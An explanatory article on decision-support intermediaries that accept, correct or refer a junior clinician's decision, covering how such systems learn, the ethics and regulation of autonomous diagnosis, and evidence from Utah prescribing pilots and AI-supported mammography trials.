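# Decision-support systems that stand between fallible users and experts: how they learn, how to design them, and how much authority to give them in diagnosis

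## What a decision-support intermediary is

A decision-support intermediary is software that stands between a person who makes a decision and a better-informed person who could check it. The software receives the decision and then lets it stand, proposes a different one, or calls in the better-informed person.

In a memory clinic, for example, a junior clinician has to class each patient as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or at risk of dementia. The clinician has the patient's age and schooling, scores on cognitive tests and perhaps some measurements from a brain scan. A senior doctor could examine the patient in full and would probably give a better answer, but senior doctors are few and have other patients to see. The queue grows if the clinic sends them every patient, but the junior clinician's mistakes go uncorrected if it sends none. The intermediary sorts the cases one by one as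 patients arrive.

The case comes from *Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2022), the paper that formulated this problem mathematically. The researchers used records of real patients from an Alzheimer's research study, but simulated the junior clinician by randomly changing the right answer some of the time. The case is a model situation, and no clinic used the system.

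### Three parties, three options

The junior clinician is the *user*, the fallible front-line person who decides first. The senior doctor is the *expert*, whose decision serves as the standard. This is a strong assumption, because it counts the senior doctor's diagnosis as "correct" even if evidence from the patient's brain contradicts it years later. The *intermediary* (called a "mediator" in the paper) consists of a *model*, which predicts from the patient's data what the expert would decide, and a rule that compares the user's decision with this prediction and picks an option. In the 2022 design, the model does not use the junior's diagnosis to make its prediction.

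When the intermediary *accepts*, the junior's diagnosis takes effect and the junior is responsible for it. Accepting has no immediate downside, but a wrong diagnosis may go unnoticed.

When the intermediary *intervenes*, it shows the junior the model's diagnosis and prompts them to reconsider. This takes the junior some time and effort, and they are still responsible for the result whether or not they accept the suggestion. Jarrett and colleagues' formulas count the model's diagnosis as the final decision. A real clinician who disagrees can keep their first diagnosis, so the formulas give the gains from intervening under full compliance.

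When it *requests*, the senior doctor examines the patient, the senior's diagnosis takes effect, and the senior is responsible for it. This option is the most expensive, but it is the only one the model learns from, because no other option reveals the right answer.

Every diagnosis therefore has a person who is accountable for it, as medicine requires. A junior who is often right is useful even when the clinic has a model, because the intermediary can accept a right answer without interrupting. If interruptions had no drawback, the intermediary could propose the model's answer every time and ignore the junior, and the system would be a machine that works alone and sometimes consults an expert.

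### Between forecasting and acting alone

In their 2022 paper, Jarrett and colleagues criticise earlier research on machine learning for decision support, most of which they say is either descriptive or prescriptive. Descriptive tools monitor, forecast, or model how people make their decisions. They cite, for example, software that predicts outcomes for children under brain monitoring in intensive care. A hospital can use such tools to audit past decisions, but they do little to guide future ones. Prescriptive tools act with as little human control as possible, as in self-driving cars or software that draws the contours on scans for lung-cancer radiotherapy. They reduce the work experts have to do, which also raises ethical objections when the stakes are high.

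In the memory clinic, a descriptive tool would only forecast how the patient's test scores will change. A prescriptive tool would enter a diagnosis. With an intermediary, the junior makes a diagnosis first and the tool then responds to it.

The distinction between the two groups is less sharp than the paper suggests. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, mention judges who consult algorithmic risk assessments and intensive care units that use risk scores. These tools only forecast, but they still influence decisions because the judge or doctor reads the forecast while deciding. An intermediary differs from a risk score in that its output depends on what the user has just decided, whereas a risk score is the same whether the doctor is about to be right or wrong.

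The intermediary controls access to the expert as well as giving advice, although it does not sign off on the diagnosis. In the 2022 set-up, the junior doctor cannot call for help independently, so if the intermediary accepts a mistaken diagnosis, the senior doctor never hears of the patient.

### Basic terms

A **probabilistic prediction** gives each decision the expert might make a probability, and the probabilities add up to 100%. For a chest X-ray, a model might give an 80% probability that the radiologist would report pneumonia and a 20% probability that the radiologist would report none. An intermediary needs these probabilities because the answer "pneumonia" alone would be the same at 51% as at 80%. It uses them to compare how likely the expert is to agree with the user and how likely the expert is to agree with the model's own best guess. When the two probabilities are close, interrupting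 the user gains little.

**Calibration.** A model is calibrated if about 70% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out that way. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in heart surgery, stresses that a model can be very good at ranking patients and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every risk that a calibrated model gives would make every figure wrong but keep the patients in the same order from safest to sickest. That does no harm if someone only wants to know whom to see first. But an intermediary weighs the chance of an error against the burden of calling the expert, so it needs accurate probabilities. If its model understates the chance of error, it will call the expert too rarely. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) called calibration the "Achilles heel" of predictive analytics. The heart-surgery review reports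 that, across medicine, studies of machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

**Epistemic uncertainty and noise.** Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of examples. If today's patient resembles nobody in the clinic's files, a few expert diagnoses of similar patients could resolve it. Noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, remains even with many examples, because the data on record do not settle the question. Suppose the files hold hundreds of patients much like today's, and the senior doctor classed half of them as normal and half as mildly impaired. Another hundred files would not help. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction.

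Both patients may be good candidates for the senior doctor. Referring either one leads to a better decision for that patient, but only the unfamiliar case also improves the model for later patients.

The two patients make the distinction look cleaner than it is. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points out that apparent noise may come from a missing measurement, and that a model may also go wrong because it is too simple for the pattern, in which case more data of the same sort won't help. A brain scan might separate the clinic's half-and-half patients at once, so whether their uncertainty counts as reducible depends on whether the clinic may order scans. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) makes this the general rule: uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource, such as more cases, more measurements or a richer model.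 *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes uncertainty that no amount of data from the place of use would remove, although one sample from elsewhere would. For the intermediary, the resource is fairly clearly the expert diagnoses it can request for this clinic's patients, so its epistemic uncertainty is, for practical purposes, whatever those diagnoses would remove.

**Regret** is the total extra loss, from the first case on, compared with an intermediary that had the expert's way of deciding built in from the start. Suppose a junior inspector in a factory judges ten batches and gets two wrong. Each uncorrected mistake is a loss of 1, and each proposed correction is a loss of 0.1. The ideal intermediary proposes two corrections and loses 0.2. An intermediary that is still learning catches one mistake and misses the other, so it loses 1.1 and its regret is 0.9. In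 ordinary machine learning, developers train a model first and then test it on new cases, so mistakes made during training don't count towards its score. Regret includes these early mistakes, which suits a clinic, where the first patient matters as much as the thousandth.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest ancestor of these systems is the classifier with a reject option, a program that may decline to answer. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read worn or smudged print, and looked for the rule that makes the fewest errors at a given rate of refusals. Chow did not consider who would read the refused characters, and *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) faults this line of work for ignoring the experts who take over. Active learning lets a program ask for help during training. Cohn, Atlas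 and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, had a program question an all-knowing "oracle", but only about cases in its "region of uncertainty", where rules that fit every example so far still disagree. If the task is to find a boundary along a line, each such question can halve the stretch left to search, while random examples mostly fall where the answer is already known. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, took into account the person who receives the refused cases, and called this learning to defer. They imagine a model that detects melanoma badly when the tumour has no pigment. A reject option would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer. They also proved that the reject option is a special case of learning to defer in which the person has the same loss on every case. Mozannar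 and Sontag later supplied a training method whose ideal solution hands a case over when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right.

In learning to defer, a model handles each case first and passes some to a person. A decision-support intermediary acts after a person has already decided, when a second, better-informed person is also available, so it has to judge the first person's answer as well as its own. Modiste, a related system described in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2025), learns which kind of help each decision-maker should get, because some people may gain nothing from seeing a model's output and others may gain nothing from consulting a senior colleague.

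### Outside medicine

The same arrangement could work wherever less experienced people make the first decision and experts are scarce. Jarrett and colleagues suggest product inspection, where a junior employee signs off a batch of goods. The intermediary can accept the decision, recommend another inspection because the model predicts a different verdict on quality, or recommend that a more senior employee take over. This closely matches the memory clinic, including in having a named employee who is responsible for the batch.

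Another of their suggestions is content moderation, where someone on a social network reports a post as a violation. The intermediary can act on the report, ask the person to reclassify the post, or pass it to one of the company's moderators. Platforms already divide this work between machines and people, but in a different order. Mozannar and Sontag describe Facebook and others as using an algorithm to filter content that is easy to detect, with human moderators screening the rest. User reports fit the scheme more loosely than the factory example does, because someone may report a post out of spite. That person is also unlikely to answer for the post's removal as an inspector answers for a faulty batch, so the platform is responsible when the intermediary accepts a bad report.

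## How much authority a machine should have in diagnosis

The designer of an intermediary must first decide what it may do without a person's agreement. The memory clinic could limit the machine to advice, so that a doctor enters every diagnosis. It could let the machine handle the easy cases alone, for instance by reporting clearly healthy patients as normal, and leave the rest to doctors. Or it could let the machine diagnose every patient. Jarrett and colleagues chose advice because they think fully autonomous diagnosis is often ethically unacceptable.

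Ethical arguments about autonomy usually concern machines that diagnose. Most of these arguments also apply to an advisory intermediary, because it controls which patients get a second look from the senior doctor.

### Someone has to answer for a diagnosis

When a wrong diagnosis harms a patient, somebody should have to explain it, pay for the damage and, if they were careless, stop practising. Software can't do any of these things. Aristotle held that people are responsible for an act if it originates in them and they know what they are doing, and on most accounts a program meets neither condition. So, the argument goes, nobody is responsible if a machine diagnoses alone, and that is unacceptable in medicine. Verdicchio and Perin (2022) analyse responsibility in terms of meaningful control and due diligence, and also reject fully automated systems in medicine.

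Someone can be responsible for a diagnosis even if the machine that made it isn't. Doctors don't re-measure the potassium level that a laboratory analyser prints out, and the laboratory or the manufacturer is responsible for a faulty analyser. A company could be responsible for a diagnosis in the same way. Since 2019 the American Medical Association's policy has been that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance for it. The argument therefore establishes only that someone must accept responsibility in advance, not that a doctor must read every case.

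Even if a company is liable for its software, it doesn't replace everything a responsible doctor does. The doctor can notice that a result doesn't fit the patient before it causes any harm. The company mostly pays afterwards, and only if the patient can show that the software was at fault.

### Blame without control

Keeping a doctor nominally in charge can make them responsible for diagnoses they can't properly check. A radiologist who has to confirm 200 machine-read X-rays in an hour has 18 seconds for each, and is responsible for every reading they sign. More time wouldn't help if the software relies on patterns that no human eye can pick out. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the human absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

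Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the worry is realistic. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 US adults a written case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the bleed, 50% sided with the patient who was suing if the AI had missed it too, compared with 73% if the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. For the cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%. Participants tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

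An earlier experiment with about 2,000 US adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), compared doctors who accepted an AI's advice with doctors who rejected it. Participants judged a doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give the standard treatment. When the AI recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their judgement of the doctor.

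Real juries hear expert witnesses and deliberate, so we shouldn't expect these percentages in court. Still, a junior clinician who overrules a correct suggestion leaves a record of it, and may be worse off than if the clinic had no machine. That gives the junior a fairly clear legal incentive to follow advice they doubt, on top of automation bias, the general tendency to follow a machine when it is wrong. A clinic can reduce this pressure by recording why a clinician disagreed and keeping the model's error rates on file.

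### Who decides what counts as ill

A diagnosis usually requires someone to choose a probability threshold, and the evidence alone doesn't determine what it should be. Suppose one clinic thinks that missing early dementia does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. If a patient's probability of having it is *p*, the expected harm of calling them well is 9*p* and the expected harm of calling them ill is 1 − *p*. The clinic should therefore call the patient ill whenever *p* is above 10%. A second clinic that considers both mistakes equally bad would do so only when *p* is above 50%. The two clinics would therefore give a patient at 30% different diagnoses, even if they used the same perfectly calibrated model.

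The argument against autonomy is that such weighing is a moral task and so belongs to people, and that a machine that issues diagnoses does it without anyone noticing. The 2022 paper by Jarrett and colleagues is a small example. It treats all mistakes as equally important "for ease of exposition", which is reasonable in a mathematical paper but would be a serious ethical decision in a clinic.

But people can do the weighing beforehand. In screening programmes, for example, a committee chooses and publishes one cut-off for everyone. Individual doctors also have thresholds, but they rarely state them and probably differ in where they set them. In this respect, a machine with a published threshold may be easier to hold to account than a group of doctors. The objection therefore limits who may set the threshold, but gives little reason to stop a machine from applying it.

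Patients differ in whether they want to be told about a possible illness. One person wants to know about a 30% risk in order to arrange their affairs, and another would find the label worse than the uncertainty. A fixed cut-off for reporting risk treats both the same unless somebody asks what they want.

### Reasons, consent and a way to object

A prediction that a patient is at risk of dementia can change their work, driving and plans for old age. Patients should be able to refuse or challenge such a prediction. They can only do so if they know the reasons for it, which a model that outputs only "at risk, 72%" does not give.

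Doctors are an imperfect standard for judging a machine's explanations, because an experienced clinician often recognises a condition at once and works out the explanation afterwards. Language models can also produce fluent, plausible explanations that may have little to do with how they reached their answers. Perhaps explanations matter less than they seem to. A patient who thinks the diagnosis is wrong mainly needs another examination by someone who doesn't start from the machine's answer, and a clinic can offer that on request without having a doctor check every patient.

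EU data-protection law takes roughly this approach. A person who consents to a fully automated decision with serious effects can still demand human review and contest the result. The EU's AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation, but only for listed sensitive uses, which exclude most diagnostic devices.

Consent is harder to secure where the machine is the only option. Telling patients that they are dealing with software is easy, and a pilot in Utah requires it, but a patient's agreement means less if the nearest doctor is three hours away.

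### Errors that repeat and skills that fade

Suppose 100 patients across a network of clinics have an unusual form of dementia, and doctors recognise it half the time. About 50 patients are misdiagnosed. If those 50 each see a second doctor whose mistakes are unrelated to the first doctor's, about 25 are still misdiagnosed. A model that never learned the unusual form misses all 100, and a second opinion from another clinic using the same model doesn't help. The model could be as accurate as the doctors overall and still misdiagnose the same kind of patient every time.

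Doctors' errors aren't independent either, since they learn from the same textbooks. Once someone has found a model's error, one update corrects it in every clinic, while retraining thousands of doctors takes years. Finding the error is harder, and it can continue indefinitely if nobody examines the patients the machine has cleared.

This is a stronger argument for regular random checks than for putting a doctor on every case. But small samples can take a long time to reveal a rare error. If one diagnosis in 200 contains the error, a weekly sample of 50 has only a 22% chance of including it. Over twelve weeks the chance rises to about 95%, though the reviewers still have to recognise the error.

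Doctors who stop doing a task may get worse at it, and clinics will still need their skills when the software fails or can't handle a case. A colonoscopy study found signs of this decline among doctors who had got used to AI. Trainees may lose more, because the machine takes over the routine cases they would have learned on. In the memory clinic, the intermediary depends on senior doctors for its training, so it will later depend on today's juniors.

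Losing a skill does little harm if its replacement works without it. Many cardiologists are probably worse with a stethoscope than their predecessors were, but their patients are better off because ultrasound shows more. A model that learns from expert diagnoses, however, depends on people who can still make them. Juniors at least keep practising if they have to commit to a diagnosis before seeing any advice.

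### When a human check does harm

A human veto can make a diagnostic system less accurate, although people usually assume it makes the system safer. If a model is right about 950 of 1,000 patients, and a clinician overrules it 60 times, correcting 20 mistakes but replacing 40 right answers with wrong ones, the number of correct diagnoses falls to 930. A veto improves accuracy only if clinicians correct more errors than they introduce, and a better model leaves them fewer to correct.

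Counting errors can mislead if they differ in seriousness. The 20 corrected cases might include a brain tumour, while the 40 new mistakes might each lead to an unnecessary follow-up visit. The clinic would then be right to keep the veto. It has to look at which errors its doctors catch rather than rely on a general principle of human oversight.

Limits on autonomy also harm people who are easy to overlook because they never reach a doctor. Suppose a district has enough doctors to see 20 patients a day, and they diagnose 90% of them correctly. A machine that is right only 85% of the time but can see 60 patients would produce 51 correct diagnoses a day instead of 18. If a doctor had to sign each one, the number would fall back to roughly what the doctors can manage. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* quotes Mello, a professor of health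 policy and law, who considers the shortage of rural providers a reason to analyze such a pilot thoughtfully.

More diagnoses help only if treatment follows. In the example, the machine also makes nine wrong diagnoses a day, compared with the doctors' two, and a district with few doctors will struggle to sort them out. Poorer places also risk being left with the machine permanently while richer ones keep their doctors. Still, someone who opposes autonomy in such a district has to compare the machine with the care people there receive, which may be none. Where there are some front-line staff, an intermediary offers a middle course. In Kenyan primary care, for example, clinicians using AI Consult kept the final decision.

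### What higher accuracy changes

AI systems are improving quickly, so it matters which of these arguments would still hold if the model agreed with the senior doctor on 99.9% of patients.

If the system were more accurate, the case for a doctor's veto would be much weaker and the argument from scarcity would be stronger. Fading skills would matter less, at least while the system kept running. Repeated errors would affect fewer patients but would be harder to find. A doctor who sees one mistake in a thousand cases will probably stop looking closely, so oversight would be more likely to become nominal.

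Even if a system misdiagnoses only one patient in a thousand, someone must answer for that mistake. Accuracy also doesn't settle the choice of threshold, because a perfect estimate of a 30% risk leaves open whether to call it an illness. Patients also keep their claim to consent and to object.

A clinic can largely meet these remaining objections without having a doctor read every case. A company or hospital can accept liability, a public body can set the threshold, and patients can have a right to a human examination. Whether a doctor should review every diagnosis then depends mainly on how often the machine is wrong and how often the doctor would notice. A builder can measure both, and should do so for each task before granting the machine autonomy on it.

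### The rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act treats most diagnostic software as high-risk, because medical-device law already requires an outside body to assess it. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article doesn't require a person to confirm each diagnosis. Its strictest rule, confirmation by two people, applies to certain systems that identify people from biometric data.

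None of this binds diagnostic devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. The later date applies to medical devices containing AI, according to FGvW's *Updates on the Medical Device Regulation*.

Article 14 may also end up applying only in part. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and it may limit the Act's requirements there, including the one on human oversight. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move medical devices to the part of the Act where Article 14 doesn't apply directly.

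A system already on the market before the deadline does not have to meet the new rules until its design changes significantly. An intermediary that keeps learning from the senior doctor could change in this way. The Act allows for learning that the builder planned and documented when it had the system assessed, so the builder should describe the expected updates at that stage.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether decision-support software counts as a medical device. Its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives its current position but isn't legally binding. The version of 29 January 2026, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces, replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

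Software escapes device regulation if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgement with recommendations and doesn't replace or direct that judgement.
- The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

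Software for patients is always a device under this reading. So is software for urgent decisions, because a hurried doctor has no time to review the reasoning and is more prone to automation bias.

In 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on software that gives one answer instead of a list. It still considers this software a device, but doesn't intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software*, call this the most consequential change in the revised guidance.

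One of the FDA's examples is software that offers a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. An intermediary's "intervene" option also gives a single answer. If the memory clinic's model puts "mildly impaired" at 55% and "normal" at 40%, proposing only "mildly impaired" would hardly fit the FDA's example. Listing all three diagnoses in order of probability would be safer, since the FDA accepts prioritised lists.

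Brain scans are a bigger obstacle. Another FDA example is software that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, using the diagnosis, age, other illnesses and the patient's preferences. The FDA would not regulate this software unless it also analysed PET scans. An intermediary that takes a finding from a radiologist's report is therefore less likely to be regulated than one that measures the brain itself.

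A company can still sell software that counts as a device, but the FDA may require evidence first. Some companies have provided that evidence and received permission for machines that work alone.

### Machines that already report alone

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which screens for eye damage caused by diabetes. Staff in a primary-care clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another screening in a year. No clinician has to interpret the photographs. In the trial behind the decision, which enrolled 900 patients, the software detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it.

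In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays. ChestLink issues a final report only when it finds no abnormality and its confidence is high. It leaves all other images to a radiologist.

Both products answer a narrow question about one kind of image, and their designers considered what happens after a mistake. If the eye software refers a patient unnecessarily, a specialist will examine them. If it wrongly clears a patient, they should be screened again within a year, and the disease usually progresses slowly. ChestLink never diagnoses illness, so its one dangerous error is to call an abnormal X-ray normal. Nobody is likely to notice that error, because no radiologist reads the image afterwards. Its results therefore need random checks, for the same reason as the diagnoses that an intermediary accepts.

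The memory clinic could follow this pattern by letting the machine clear patients who are very probably normal and inviting them back after a year. Letting the machine tell people on its own that they are at risk of dementia would be a much larger step.

Professional bodies differ on who should be responsible when AI is used in diagnosis. European and North American radiology societies said in a 2019 joint statement that radiologists would remain ultimately responsible for patient care. The American Medical Association's policy allows for autonomous systems if the developer accepts liability. These positions are compatible when a radiologist uses AI as an aid, but they conflict when AI produces a report that no radiologist has read.

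### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah began two pilots in 2026 in which software may eventually issue prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Both cover prescribing within a fixed list, and neither gives the software general authority to diagnose. The state runs them as a "regulatory sandbox", in which it suspends certain rules for one company for a limited time in return for agreed safeguards.

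The company Doctronic started in January by renewing prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, including drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A clinician has already prescribed the medicine, so the software does not have to make the diagnosis. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a doctor checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before they go out, and reviewers later sample about 10%. Between these stages, according to Stanford FSI, doctors review the next 1,000 after they go out. The software refers complex cases to clinicians, much as an intermediary requests an expert.

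Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill at that point. Hooper Lundy reports that the incidents so far ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" for patients. That is mildly reassuring, but doctors could still stop a bad renewal during that period, so it is weak evidence of how the system performs alone.

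Nolla Health's year-long pilot, which began on 5 October, goes a step further because the software issues first prescriptions. The pilot serves adults with acne, excluding severe cases. The software can choose only topical treatments from preapproved pathways, based on photographs of the face and answers to set questions. It still has to judge whether a patient fits the programme, which is a small diagnostic task.

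Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that review by doctors becomes lighter in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, the software prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) adds that doctors review decisions daily in the second stage, but says this stage covers 500 patients rather than 400.

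Utah has also written into a contract the company liability that defenders of autonomy propose. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. The state doesn't endorse the product, and injured patients keep their legal remedies except where the agreement grants specific relief.

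Federal law is less settled. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that a state can suspend only its own rules, and asks whether the software is a medical device that needed FDA permission. Under the FDA's January guidance, it appears to be a device, both because it analyses medical photographs and because it serves patients directly.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's treatment recommendations in real cases. This figure doesn't show how serious the disagreements were or whether the patients' skin improved. The staged review will provide better evidence, but even if doctors find no serious errors among 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be about 0.6%. That uncertainty may be acceptable for acne creams, but a clinic that used the same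 staged review for dementia would need far more patients and might wait years to learn which diagnoses were right.

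## Choosing who decides first, who sees what, and who can be called

Once a clinic has decided what the machine may do without a person's agreement, it must choose who assesses the patient first, whether that person sees the machine's answer before giving their own, and when to involve the senior doctor. The same model can give quite different results under different arrangements, because each arrangement leaves a different kind of mistake uncorrected.

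Take one patient at the memory clinic, a retired teacher of 72. She is mildly impaired, but her long schooling helps her score well on memory tests. Twice in the past month she got lost on her way home, and her daughter knows this. Nobody at the clinic has asked the daughter, though a senior doctor who gave the teacher a full examination would.

### The user decides and the machine checks

Jarrett and colleagues proposed an intermediary with this layout in 2022. The junior clinician examines the teacher and enters "normal" before seeing the machine's output. If the model also predicts "normal", the intermediary will probably accept the diagnosis and the teacher goes home. If her brain scan points to impairment, the intermediary may show the junior "mildly impaired" or call the senior doctor. The junior is responsible for the diagnosis unless the senior takes over, and the senior spends time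 only on patients whose diagnosis still looks doubtful after the junior's attempt.

The model can use only what somebody recorded. The teacher's file doesn't mention that she got lost, so her data look the same as those of a healthy woman with the same scores. AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes in Kenyan primary care, has the same limit. A form that requires the junior to interview a relative might solve this, but a more accurate model wouldn't.

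Breast screening offers a large-scale test of this layout. In many European programmes, two specialists read every mammogram, and a joint meeting or an arbitrator settles difficult cases. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran an AI alongside this routine for 10,889 women in Aberdeen. The specialists finished first and saw the AI's opinion only if it favoured recalling a woman they had cleared.

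That happened 1,345 times. Reviewers looked again, mostly for under 30 seconds, and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 other cancers. Four of the 11 had already gone through arbitration, so a second look at a marked spot can help even after specialists have conferred. In the intermediary's terms, each alert was a request, because other people took over the decision.

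### The machine decides and hands over hard cases

Here the teacher takes her tests with a technician, and the model makes the first decision. If it is confident enough, the clinic sends her the result; otherwise, a doctor examines her. CoDoC, a system for medical images, learns from past cases when to hand a case to a doctor.

The teacher's scores are good, so she probably gets a letter that says "normal". No doctor has met her, and her daughter has had no chance to mention the problem. The company or clinic that accepted liability for automatic results is responsible. This layout cannot catch a mistake made with high confidence, because only doubtful cases reach a person. It saves the most expert time, although the cases that reach experts are harder than average and will each take longer.

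In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), Sossavi, Roy and Molière distinguish two ways for AI to sort mammograms. A "gate-keeper" clears the least suspicious ones and leaves the rest to people. "Decision referral" also automatically recalls the women whose mammograms are most suspicious. In their meta-analysis of 13 studies and about a million examinations, systems in which AI sorted the cases, including these two, found about as many cancers as conventional reading, with 11% fewer recalls and 44–70% fewer initial readings.

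Most of those studies simulated the layout on old records. A woman flagged only by the AI had usually had no further tests at the time, so researchers can't tell whether the AI was right. A simulation also can't show how radiologists change their behaviour when they know that an AI has already analysed the images.

### The machine sorts patients by risk

A machine can also decide how much human attention each patient gets and leave the diagnosis to people. In the memory clinic, patients with a low risk score would see only the junior, while those with a high score would also see the senior. The doctors remain responsible, and the senior's time goes to high-scoring patients. The teacher's score is low, so only the junior examines her. This arrangement cannot catch the junior's mistakes on low-scoring patients.

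The best evidence on sorting comes from MASAI, a randomised trial at four Swedish screening sites. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth at each score. One radiologist read those that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots. The radiologists were told to keep these marks hidden until they had finished their own reading, and to recall any woman in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

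*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a randomised trial of 105,934 women. The researchers randomised the women between April 2021 and December 2022, then followed them for at least two years to count interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one and tend to be aggressive.

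| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers. The two groups unnecessarily recalled nearly the same number of women, 772 with AI and 765 without.

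Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a rise of up to 20%. So the trial gives good evidence that removing the second reader for most women did no serious harm by this measure, but it does not establish whether the AI reduced interval cancers.

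The higher sensitivity is also ambiguous, because finding harmless cancers would raise it too. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have surfaced within two years. Later screening rounds would presumably have found some of them, and others might never have caused harm. It is somewhat reassuring that 53 of the 76 were invasive and that the least aggressive non-invasive cancers did not increase.

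MASAI tested the whole package, so it can't separate the effects of its parts. Sorting alone only removes readers, so the extra cancers were probably found because of the marks, the visible scores or the rule for the top 1%.

### Tags and a safety net in German screening

The German PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) combined sorting with a check on the user. It followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose, image by image, whether to use a viewer with AI support.

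The software tagged the least suspicious 57% of images as normal, and radiologists saw these tags before reading. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing until a radiologist had judged the image unsuspicious. It then displayed an alert marking the location and prompting the radiologist to reconsider. This "safety net" corresponds to the intermediary's "intervene" option, because the same person decides again. It can't prevent an unnecessary recall, because it appears only when a radiologist has judged an image unsuspicious.

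Radiologists saw alerts on 2,233 images and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some. They don't yet know how many of the rejected alerts also pointed to cancers.

In PRAIM, after statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were about the same. The adjustment matters because some radiologists used the AI viewer for images tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the two groups of images differed from the start. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without. PRAIM is larger than MASAI, but its estimate depends on how well the adjustment worked. The publication also has no results on interval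 cancers, which require two to three years of follow-up.

The researchers couldn't measure how long radiologists took when they read without AI, so PRAIM gives no direct figure for the work saved. Radiologists who used the AI viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on images tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. The researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the images tagged normal, readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, while cancer detection would have stayed 16.7% above the control group's.

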